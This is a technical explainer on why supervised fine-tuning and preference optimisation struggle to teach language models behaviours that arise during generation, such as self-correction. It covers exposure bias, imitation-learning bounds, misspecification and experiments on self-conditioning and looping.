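# Limits of supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation for teaching generation-time behaviours

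## What a generation-time behaviour is and how models are trained

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation are two standard ways of turning a pretrained language model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Both use finished texts. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers, while preference optimisation uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Some behaviours people want from an assistant arise only while it is generating an answer, such as catching an arithmetic slip in the previous line or stopping a harmful reply halfway through. Finished texts may contain few examples of these behaviours, and how far they can still teach them is disputed. Following the dispute requires a fairly precise understanding of how a model generates text and how training changes it.

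### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the prompt together with everything it has written so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The text that the model reads at a given step is the *prefix*. The rule that leads from prefixes to probabilities is the model's *policy*, $\pi_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for the weights. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the next-token probabilities:

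$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

where $y_{<T}$ means the tokens before position $T$, and likewise $y_{<t}$ those before any position $t$. In their survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the prefix as a state and the next token as an action, the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. That view separates two things that can go wrong. A model may seldom reach a useful prefix, or it may reach one and then give too little probability to the right next token. The two interact, because every token the model picks becomes part of all later prefixes.

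Generating text one token at a time does not by itself rule out any behaviour. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that, by the chain rule of probability, a sufficiently expressive next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution over texts exactly. That includes a distribution in which a correction follows every mistake. However, a given training method may not find such a predictor.

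### Behaviours that the prompt does not settle

A *generation-time behaviour* is one whose right moment depends on what the model has written so far or on what it knows, so it can't be determined from the prompt alone. By contrast, if a user asks for an answer in French or as a numbered list, the language or format is fixed before the first token. Language and format are properties of the whole text, and a French demonstration shows the desired property at every position.

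The clearest example of a generation-time behaviour is a model correcting its own mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked a model what 1 + 1 is and inserted "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply. The model ended its turn without correcting the error. When the same sentence was in the user's message, the model replied that the answer is 2. Backtracking is similar, since it makes sense only after an approach has failed. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) identifies backtracking and verification as the most important behaviours in its experiments on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Refusing partway through a reply is also a generation-time behaviour, since the reason to stop may be a harmful passage that the model has already begun. So is ending an answer. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015),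 in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the vocabulary contains a special end-of-sequence token and generation stops when the model produces it. The model therefore assigns a probability to stopping, as it does to any other next token.

Whether a model should admit ignorance or call a tool depends on what it knows or can do, so the right choice for the same prompt varies between models. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for tool-call decisions, sorts them by whether a model has to judge its ability to compute the answer, its knowledge of a fact, or its ability to trace a procedure reliably. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave 4,000 arithmetic problems to four open models ten times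 each without tools, and counted a calculator as unnecessary only if all ten answers were right. The problems that needed a calculator differed from model to model. When given a calculator, the models either called it unnecessarily or failed to call it when they needed it on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of problems. Qwen3-8B called it unnecessarily on 38.2 per cent, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed to call it when needed on 39.0 per cent. Treating one wrong answer in ten as evidence of need is strict, and a looser test would change these totals, but the same training demonstration of a calculator call can still be right for one model and wrong for another.

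### What supervised fine-tuning adjusts

SFT starts from a dataset $D$ of prompts with example outputs, usually called demonstrations, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

At each position in a demonstration, supervised fine-tuning changes the weights to raise the probability that the model gives to the next token in the demonstration. The loss has the same form as the pretraining loss set out in the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, but the text is different, and usually only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss.

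During training, the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ in the formula come from the demonstration, regardless of what the model would have written. This is called *teacher forcing*, which *Professor Forcing* (2016) traces to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989 on recurrent networks, an older kind of sequence model. When the model is in use, there is no demonstration, so the earlier tokens come from the model itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and how much harm it does is a separate question.

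To illustrate the mismatch, suppose that every demonstration of 17 × 24 reads "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", but the model in use writes "17 × 20 = 320". No prefix in the fine-tuning data contains an error like this. If each number counts as one token, SFT affects the relevant probabilities as follows.

| Prefix, after the prompt | Next token in the demonstrations | Direct effect of SFT |
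|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = | 340 | Raises 340, lowers all rivals, including 320 |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = | 68 | Raises 68, lowers all rivals |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = | 408 | Raises 408, lowers all rivals |
| 17 × 20 = 320, | (prefix never occurs) | None |
| 17 × 20 = 320, 17 × 4 = 68, | (prefix never occurs) | None |

The loss determines how strongly an update pushes each token's score up or down. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a score is that token's probability, minus one if it is the next token in the demonstration. If the next token is 340, and the model gives 340 a probability of 0.90 and 320 a probability of 0.06, the update pushes 340's score up with a strength of 0.10 and 320's down with a strength of 0.06. The update applies no such push to any token after "17 ×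 20 = 320," because the loss has no term for that prefix.

Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations still changes the model's probabilities after a wrong intermediate result, because the same weights are used for all prefixes. Whether the model becomes more or less likely to correct the error depends on how the training generalises, and either is plausible. The continuation "17 × 4 = 68, 320 + 68 = 388" fits the demonstrated pattern, even though 320 is wrong. Clean demonstrations also make words like "wait" less likely after correct intermediate results, and this could carry over to wrong ones. However, the pretraining data contain many examples of people correcting themselves, and better arithmetic may help the model recognise that 320 is wrong.

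It helps to split the chance of an uncorrected slip in two:

$$P(\text{uncorrected slip}) = P(\text{slip}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{repair} \mid \text{slip})\bigr)$$

SFT on clean solutions directly affects only the first factor, the slip rate. If slips fall from 6 per cent to 2 per cent and the model still corrects one in ten of them, uncorrected slips fall from 5.4 to 1.8 per cent. That improvement may be enough for many applications. But accuracy has risen without any change in self-correction, so higher test scores alone cannot show that a model has learned to correct itself.

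Tsui counted words that can signal a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "hold on", in post-training datasets. In five sets of ordinary answers, among them OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback, the median example contained none and the 95th percentile was one. Even these counts overstate corrections, since "but" has many other uses. In two datasets of reasoning traces, the long working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, the medians were 30 and 170. The 17 × 24 demonstrations therefore resemble conventional fine-tuning data much more than the newer reasoning data, where changes of direction are common. The slips in reasoning data come from the model that wrote the traces, which may not be the model being trained.

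An early remedy was to include the model's own tokens in the training prefixes. At each position, Bengio and colleagues chose at random whether the model would read the true previous token or one of its own, and made its own more likely as training went on. On image captioning, this raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding the model only its own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2. Part of the problem is that a prefix containing a mistake needs a target written for that prefix, but the targets still come from the demonstration. In the multiplication example, after the model's own "320", training would push towards "17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", which reaches the right total but contradicts the model's first step. *Professor Forcing* relays a similar objection by Ferenc Huszár, that the method may fail to converge to the correct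 model even with unlimited data and capacity.

### Preference pairs and rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

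Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ measures how much more likely the preferred output is under the model being trained than under the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected output. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is normally the model after SFT. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the trained model close to the reference. The loss falls as $\Delta_w$ increases relative to $\Delta_l$, and pairs that the current model misorders more badly get more weight. Because the loss depends only on the difference between $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$, it does not determine whether the probability of either output rises or falls.

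Since the log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, DPO also trains only at prefixes that occur in its dataset, but these can include mistakes. Suppose the preferred answer is the clean solution and the rejected one is "17 × 20 = 320, 17 × 4 = 68, 320 + 68 = 388". The two texts are identical up to "17 × 20 =", so their contributions cancel. At the next token, the update favours 340 over 320. It then lowers the probability of the rest of the rejected text, at prefixes that contain the slip. SFT on clean demonstrations never trains at such prefixes. Still, the words "no, that should be 340" appear in neither answer, and whether they gain any of the freed probability again depends on generalisation. A pair in which both answers open with the slip and only the preferred one repairs it would train the repair itself, but someone has to think of building such pairs.

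In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates complete outputs, called rollouts. A reward function or an automatic checker scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model writes "320" in some of its rollouts, the training covers what it does next.

### Whose outputs, and when

Researchers classify training data in several ways that are easy to confuse. *On-policy* data are outputs sampled from the model being trained, in its current or a very recent state. *Off-policy* data come from anywhere else, such as people, another model or an old checkpoint. *Offline* training uses a dataset fixed before training starts, while *online* training keeps generating new outputs. Zhao and colleagues insist that who produced the text is a separate question from whether the dataset is fixed. For example, if a stronger model writes new solutions throughout a student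 model's training, the data are online but off-policy.

In the standard DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample two answers to each prompt from the reference model, have people label them, and train on the fixed set. These data are on-policy at the first update but match the model a little less with each further update. According to the RLHF Book, work on preference tuning often uses "on-policy" loosely to include this case, whereas in RL the term means data from exactly the current model. Papers that report on the value of on-policy data therefore do not always use the term in the same sense.

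*Off-model* data are off-policy data that a different model wrote. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that separates the effect of off-model data from that of off-policy data in general. Models answered under an instruction to talk like a pirate, and each model was then trained on its own pirate answers with the instruction removed. These answers are off-policy, because the model would be very unlikely to write them under the normal prompt, but they are not off-model. Training on them did little or no damage to capabilities, except on a test that penalises the style itself. Training on answers from other models often did much more damage.

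The same loss function can be used offline, online or anywhere in between. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested DPO across this range by varying how many updates passed before the copy of the model that generates the answers received the new weights. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) calls the dichotomy often inaccurate in practice, since an offline algorithm with a regularly refreshed dataset is in effect an online one. The SFT loss can also be used with either fixed or refreshed data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applies it to answers resampled from the current model, to make them shorter. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way soon wrote much shorter solutions and kept its accuracy,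 while a variant trained on a fixed dataset shortened them only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy. So when "SFT" fails at something, the cause may be the loss, the source of the texts, or the fact that the texts are out of date, and an experiment that changes all of these at once cannot show which is responsible.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares learning from a stronger model's outputs to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions that a novice rarely reaches. People do learn chess from grandmasters' games, though, so the comparison does not establish when training on fixed outputs transfers to the prefixes that a model generates itself. Experiments need to determine this separately for each behaviour.

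## How errors accumulate when a model reads its own output

Researchers worry that exposure bias makes errors accumulate. One mistake would put the model on a prefix unlike those in its training data, where a second mistake is more likely, so the output would get worse as it gets longer. Robotics researchers encountered this problem long before anyone fine-tuned a chatbot. Recordings of a good driver rarely show the car at the edge of the road, so a car that learns to steer from them can make a small error and end up in a situation it wasn't trained for. Training on an expert's states and actions is called *behaviour cloning*. SFT is an instance of it, with prefixes as the states and next tokens as the actions, and much of the theory carries over.

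### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classical result, a limit on how much damage the mismatch can do. Suppose that a learner departs from the expert with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step, on states that the expert visits. An output has $H$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. As long as the learner has made no error, it is still on the expert's path and $\varepsilon$ applies. The probability that it has left the path by any given step is at most the sum of the per-step error rates, which comes to $\varepsilon H$ over the whole output. Off the path, $\varepsilon$ gives no information about the learner, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Each of the $H$ steps then adds at most $\varepsilon H$ to the expected cost:

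$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon H^2$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert.

With an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ per token and an output of $H = 1{,}000$ tokens, the chance of an error-free output is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. If the model never recovers from an error, an average of about 368 tokens contain or follow one. If it recovers at once, only the wrong tokens count, and there is about one on average. The table below covers other lengths and an intermediate case, in which each token after an error has a 1-in-20 chance of putting the output right again.

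| Output length | Chance of no error | Affected tokens, no recovery | Affected tokens, slow recovery | Affected tokens, immediate recovery | Bound $\varepsilon H^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 368 | 19 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9,001 | 196 | 10 | 100,000 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens multiplies the damage by about 75 if the model never recovers from its errors, but by only about 12 if it recovers even slowly. The bound stops being informative at 1,000 tokens, where it equals the length of the whole output.

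Some tasks do behave this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes grows quadratically as long as errors are rare. With the figures above, its formula gives 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps. This is fewer than 368 because a position counts as wrong only when the number of slips so far is odd, so a second slip cancels the first.

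For language, the argument is often put more simply. If each token is right with probability $p$, an output of $H$ tokens is right with probability $p^H$, which shrinks towards zero as $H$ grows. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, connect the assumptions behind this to a 2023 slide deck by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which includes a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They also point out that the same formula has an optimistic reading, because small gains in accuracy allow much longer outputs. A model succeeds half the time at a length of $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which is about 690 steps at 99.9 per cent accuracy and about 6,900 at 99.99 per cent.

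All of this assumes that $\varepsilon$ stays the same as outputs get longer and that the learner does not recover from its mistakes. Both assumptions are questionable. In language, it is also somewhat unclear what $\varepsilon$ measures, because a token that differs from the expert's may be just as good.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues went after the second assumption. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works in rounds:

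1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the learner and record every state that it visits.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor learner reaches states that a better one never would. At the end, the experimenter keeps the policy that does best in validation.

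In DAgger, the learner's output determines the states, and the expert only labels them. In the multiplication example from the previous section, the learner writes "17 × 20 = 320," and the expert has to supply what comes next. A competent expert would start a correction, which then becomes a training target.

After enough rounds, roughly in proportion to $uH$, the guarantee is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon_N H + O(1)$$

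where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states from the $N$ rounds. The new quantity, $u$, measures recoverability. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs only a few steps to get back on course, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows linearly with length, as in the slow-recovery column of the table, where $u$ is about 20. If one wrong action ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $H$, the bound is quadratic again, and DAgger has no provable advantage.

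Whether an error is recoverable therefore depends on the task and the expert. A model can correct a wrong intermediate product in one sentence if it has not yet given the answer, but a file that an agent has deleted may be permanently lost. Even when the expert can recover easily, $\varepsilon_N$ will be large if the learner cannot imitate the recovery.

DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training. Ross and colleagues used a human driver for a racing game and a near-optimal planner for *Super Mario Bros.*, and DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both. No person could label every prefix a language model writes, but a teacher model can, which is essentially how on-policy distillation works.

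### A bound that does not grow with length

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the gap between imitation from a fixed dataset and interactive imitation disappears when the learner minimises the log-loss, which is the loss that SFT uses. For years, theorists had taken the quadratic bound as evidence that imitation from a fixed dataset is inherently worse. The paper disputes the bound's first assumption, that $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, because a longer demonstration contains more evidence about the expert as well as more places for the learner to go wrong.

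Their analysis treats each output as a single object. The token losses in SFT add up to minus the log-probability of the whole output, so minimising them is maximum-likelihood estimation over whole outputs, with $n$ demonstrations as $n$ independent samples. Standard statistical theory then applies. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that training can choose from, and suppose that the expert is one of them, which is the realisable case. In the form that Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give for the result, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

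$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The distance $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over complete outputs. Its square is the sum, over all outputs, of the squared difference between the square roots of the output's probabilities under the two policies. If output quality is scored between 0 and 1, the learner's average score is at most $D$ below the expert's. The length $H$ does not appear in either the bound on $D$ or the bound on the score gap. With $10^{20}$ candidate policies, $\delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 demonstrations, $D$ is at most about 0.10, whether the outputs have 100 tokens or 100,000.

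The new result is consistent with the quadratic bound. If the expert is deterministic, the new result limits the chance of *any* departure in a whole output to some $c/n$, where $c$ does not depend on length. The average error per step is then about $c/(nH)$, and substituting that into $\varepsilon H^2$ gives $cH/n$, which is linear in $H$. The quadratic bound still holds for a given $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ shrinks as demonstrations get longer. The linear rate requires the policy to share its parameters across positions, as a language model does. If every position had its own policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with $H$ and the quadratic rate would return.

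Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, online imitation cannot improve on this. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance did not deteriorate as episodes got longer. The performance of small transformers that generated text was also largely independent of length, although the researchers call these results more nuanced.

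It is unclear how much of this reassurance extends to a real chatbot. People who write demonstrations are not deterministic. For stochastic experts, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth is unavoidable when every step can earn a separate reward, unless something like recoverability holds. The bound is also too loose to take literally, because a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that the bound is uninformative until $n$ exceeds 150 billion demonstrations. More refined ways of measuring the size of a model class exist, but the theorem is best read as a statement about how error scales with length. The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, but Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a path-finding task where next-token training fails to find the right solution even though the transformer has ample capacity for it.

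The guarantee is also limited for generation-time behaviours. If the expert never makes a mistake, a learner close to the expert rarely makes one, so the guarantee barely constrains what the learner does after a mistake.

### When the model cannot match its teacher

The theorem also needs $\Pi$ to contain the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when it does not, which is the case of misspecification. They compare the trained policy with the best one that the class has to offer:

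$$D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi^*) + (\text{a term that vanishes as } n \text{ grows})$$

If the approximation factor $C$ were 1, training would eventually find a policy as good as the best available. For the log-loss, $C$ provably grows at least in proportion to the output length $H$. If the best policy in the class is at a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert, training on 1,000-token outputs can produce a policy at a squared distance of around 0.1, ignoring constants. In the worst cases $C$ is infinite, because the log-loss is infinite on any text to which a policy gives zero probability.

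Suppose that a small student model can turn out in only two ways. Student A writes nonsense from beginning to end on 1 prompt in 10,000 and makes no errors on the rest. Student B has a 1-in-10,000 chance of writing a wrong token at every position and carries on normally afterwards. Over 1,000-token outputs, both average 0.1 wrong tokens per output, so counting token errors cannot distinguish them. But only 0.01 per cent of A's outputs contain errors, compared with 9.5 per cent of B's. Counting errors on the students' own rollouts does not help, because the averages are the same there too.

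Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that adds up token-wise losses, including those that online imitation algorithms use, has an approximation factor of at least order $H$. Their modified log-loss comes close to this limit. The limit therefore applies even when DAgger-style training puts the right prefixes into the dataset, if the student is too weak to fit the labels.

The data contain enough information to keep $C$ constant. A different estimator, which compares policies with one another over whole sequences, does this, but it requires a min-max optimisation that is impractical at scale. For a simplified class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can bring $C$ down to a constant or anything near it. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, they can divide $C$ by any fixed number in polynomial time, though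 larger reductions need more computation.

Whether a large $C$ matters in practice again depends on whether the model can recover from its errors. The Hellinger distance treats an output with one odd token much like pure nonsense. Student B is good enough for most purposes, and readers would hardly notice its slips in an essay. Student A is far better for a long proof or a program, where a single wrong symbol can invalidate the whole output.

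Rohatgi and colleagues give distilling a large teacher into a small student as one example of misspecification. The teacher's next-token probabilities depend on facts and computations that may exceed the student's capacity. If the teacher can multiply two three-digit numbers without writing out the steps and the student can't, no setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's confident answer for every such pair. More demonstrations of the same kind do not help. Missing information has the same effect, as when the teacher has read a hidden instruction or a reference solution that is absent from the student's prefix.

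By contrast, the distribution of outputs that a model samples from itself under the same prompt is realisable, because its current weights already produce it. Keeping only the best of those outputs changes the target, which is then no longer guaranteed to be realisable, though it still consists of texts the model can write. In practice, misspecification is a matter of degree, and a student nearly as capable as its teacher may match it closely enough for length to matter little.

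### Early measurements on language models

Theory cannot settle how large the effect is in an actual language model. Two early attempts to measure it came to opposite conclusions.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, reasoned that if reading its own text harms a model's output, the model should do better after human text. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it a 20-token opening, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 tokens that came either from a real article or from the model. Then they scored the next 20 tokens the model generated. Real prefixes improved the automatic scores by about 1 per cent at most. Human raters judged 250 continuations in each condition and scored those that followed real prefixes about 1 per cent higher for quality and 3 per cent higher for consistency with the context. If errors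 accumulate, these gaps should grow with the length of the prefix, but none clearly did.

He and colleagues also built a test in which the true distribution was known exactly. Their 16-layer model served as the source, and a 4-layer student learned from its samples. The student's next-token probabilities diverged from the source's by only 0 to 3 per cent more when the prefix came from the student than when it came from the source. When they shuffled the words of the prefix, the divergence rose by almost 90 per cent, so the method can detect a harmful prefix. Even then, the effect of the shuffling faded as the model generated more text, which they called self-recovery.

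Because the figures are ratios, they can be small even when a model performs badly. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored its context would show no exposure bias on this test. The 4-layer student was also a poor copy of its source even on clean prefixes, and a small percentage of a large error can still be a fair amount of error. More importantly for this subject, the tests measured fluency and topic, so a model that returned to grammatical prose after scrambled words might still fail to withdraw a false claim.

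In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) applied the imitation-learning theory directly. They used the smallest GPT-2 model, with 117 million parameters, and treated another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, as the expert. The small model continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, writing up to 512 tokens per continuation. At each position, they measured how far its next-token distribution was from the expert's. If errors did not accumulate, the sum of these distances over the model's own text would equal its per-token error on real text multiplied by the length. They measured exposure bias as the excess over that amount.

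| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Greedy (always the likeliest token) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Top-p sampling | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

The accumulated error grew faster than linearly, at a rate Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic. They also found that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, does not capture this growth. Perplexity correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with the error on real text, but only at 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. This makes sense because perplexity is computed on human-written prefixes.

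Although growth was near-quadratic, the observed excess of 25 to 70 per cent was much closer to no accumulation than to the theoretical worst case, which would be around 50,000 per cent at 500 tokens. It was still much more than He and colleagues found, even for plain sampling, which both groups used. The results may be less contradictory than they look, because Arora's texts were several times longer and the two groups used different measures of divergence.

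The comparison between decoding methods is the most convincing part of the evidence. The weights are identical in every row, so the differences must come from the prefixes that each method produces. However, the comparison can't establish whether the expert's predictions were right. The expert was a GPT-2 with the same kind of training as the model under test, and pages of repeated sentences are just as unlike its training data. Some of the excess may reflect differences between the two models' predictions on such text.

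### Models that read their own mistakes

These models were small by current standards and had not been fine-tuned as assistants. Sinha and colleagues tested much stronger models on a task that has unambiguous answers and needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to integers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word and the model replies with the running total.

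Sinha and colleagues had Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters, keep a running total by adding a new number each turn. They scored each turn by whether the model had added the new number correctly to its own previous total, so an early mistake could not by itself make later turns wrong. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the chance that the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made no mistake fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent, that would have taken 69 turns, so accuracy was falling as the conversation went on.

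Accuracy might fall over a long conversation because of its length or because the model is reading its own earlier errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's side of the conversation with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, which they call the *self-conditioning* effect. Scale largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but got worse when the history contained errors.

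This is stronger causal evidence than either of the earlier studies offers, since only the errors in the context changed. It is less clear that the effect is exposure bias, which concerns unfamiliar prefixes. A transcript full of wrong sums may be unfamiliar, or it may resemble training text in which wrong sums are followed by more wrong sums. Pretraining data include text by careless authors, and predicting that text well means assigning a higher probability to mistakes after earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar when they compare the effect to in-context learning, the ability to pick up patterns from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at this, which would explain why size did not help. If this account is right, a model needs training in which corrections follow errors, and training on more text that merely contains errors could make the problem worse.

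Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write a long chain-of-thought before each reply, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to answer correctly, or removing old reasoning from the context may give each turn a fresh start. The second explanation fits two results. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and a non-thinking Gemma3 model stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns. Asking models to recheck their previous total was less successful. It helped Gemma3 at first but used up the context window, and it made almost no difference to the thinking models. These results do not isolate the contribution of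 reinforcement learning.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tried got beyond six. GPT-5, a frontier model of 2025, reached 2,176 with thinking. Its error rate per step must have been about 1 in 10,000 or lower if it never corrected itself, but could have been higher if it did. We can't tell from the score whether it corrected itself, but in either case it met the accuracy threshold despite the long output.

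The task is artificial, and real agents have more ways to fail. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20 per cent of them on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. They based these judgements on transcripts in which an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. This evidence is suggestive, but without a rewritten history for comparison it cannot show that the first mistake caused the later ones, because an agent that misunderstands its task would also repeat its mistakes.

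### Loops in distilled reasoning models

Some reasoning models repeat the same passage until they run out of tokens. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that this can happen without any accumulation of errors, so exposure bias need not be the cause. They gave open models problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times.

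With greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 looped in 30 per cent of its responses, compared with 4 per cent for its teacher, QwQ-32B. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 76 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters and 37 per cent at 32 billion. The small OpenThinker3 looped more often on harder problems, in 51 per cent of responses to the hardest and 13 per cent of responses to the easiest. A perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more often than the teacher does, so the students must have learned something wrong. That fits misspecification well, though weak optimisation would produce the same pattern.

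In one case, Pipis and colleagues stopped the student just before its final loop and had the teacher continue from there. The teacher made substantial progress without looping. In DAgger's terms, this prefix was recoverable and a teacher's label there would have been useful, though this is a single example.

In one experiment, small transformers were trained on a maze-like graph to find out how a learning error turns into a loop. A walker begins at a start node, moves to a junction with five exits, and has to pick the one that leads to the goal. In the training data, the walker takes the right exit with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. Returning is easy to learn, but choosing the right exit is hard, for the reason that Bachmann and Nagarajan identified. A model that cannot tell the exits apart spreads the 0.7 evenly and gives each 0.14, which makes going back,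 at 0.3, the most likely single move. Under greedy decoding, the model therefore goes back every time it reaches the junction. Accuracy was 5.5 per cent, well below the 20 per cent that random guessing would achieve.

The probabilities are already wrong on the first visit to the junction, when the prefix comes straight from the training distribution, so the error doesn't require an unfamiliar prefix. Pipis and colleagues prove this more generally. When a learner cannot distinguish $n$ hard actions that share a total probability of $1-p$, maximum likelihood gives each of them $(1-p)/n$, while an easy alternative keeps its full $p$. With enough hard actions, the easy one becomes the most likely choice.

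Repetition can then make the loop harder to leave. In real models, Pipis and colleagues saw confidence in the repeated text grow with each repetition. They reproduced this in the maze by replacing 1 training example in 1,000 with a walk that goes back and forth forever between the start and the junction. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued. A perfect learner would behave in much the same way. An ordinary walk makes one round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so it makes five in a row with probability of about 0.0004. After five round trips, the odds are therefore more than two to one that the text is one of the rare endless walks. Here self-conditioning is a correct inference from the training data, which supports reading Sinha's results as pattern continuation.

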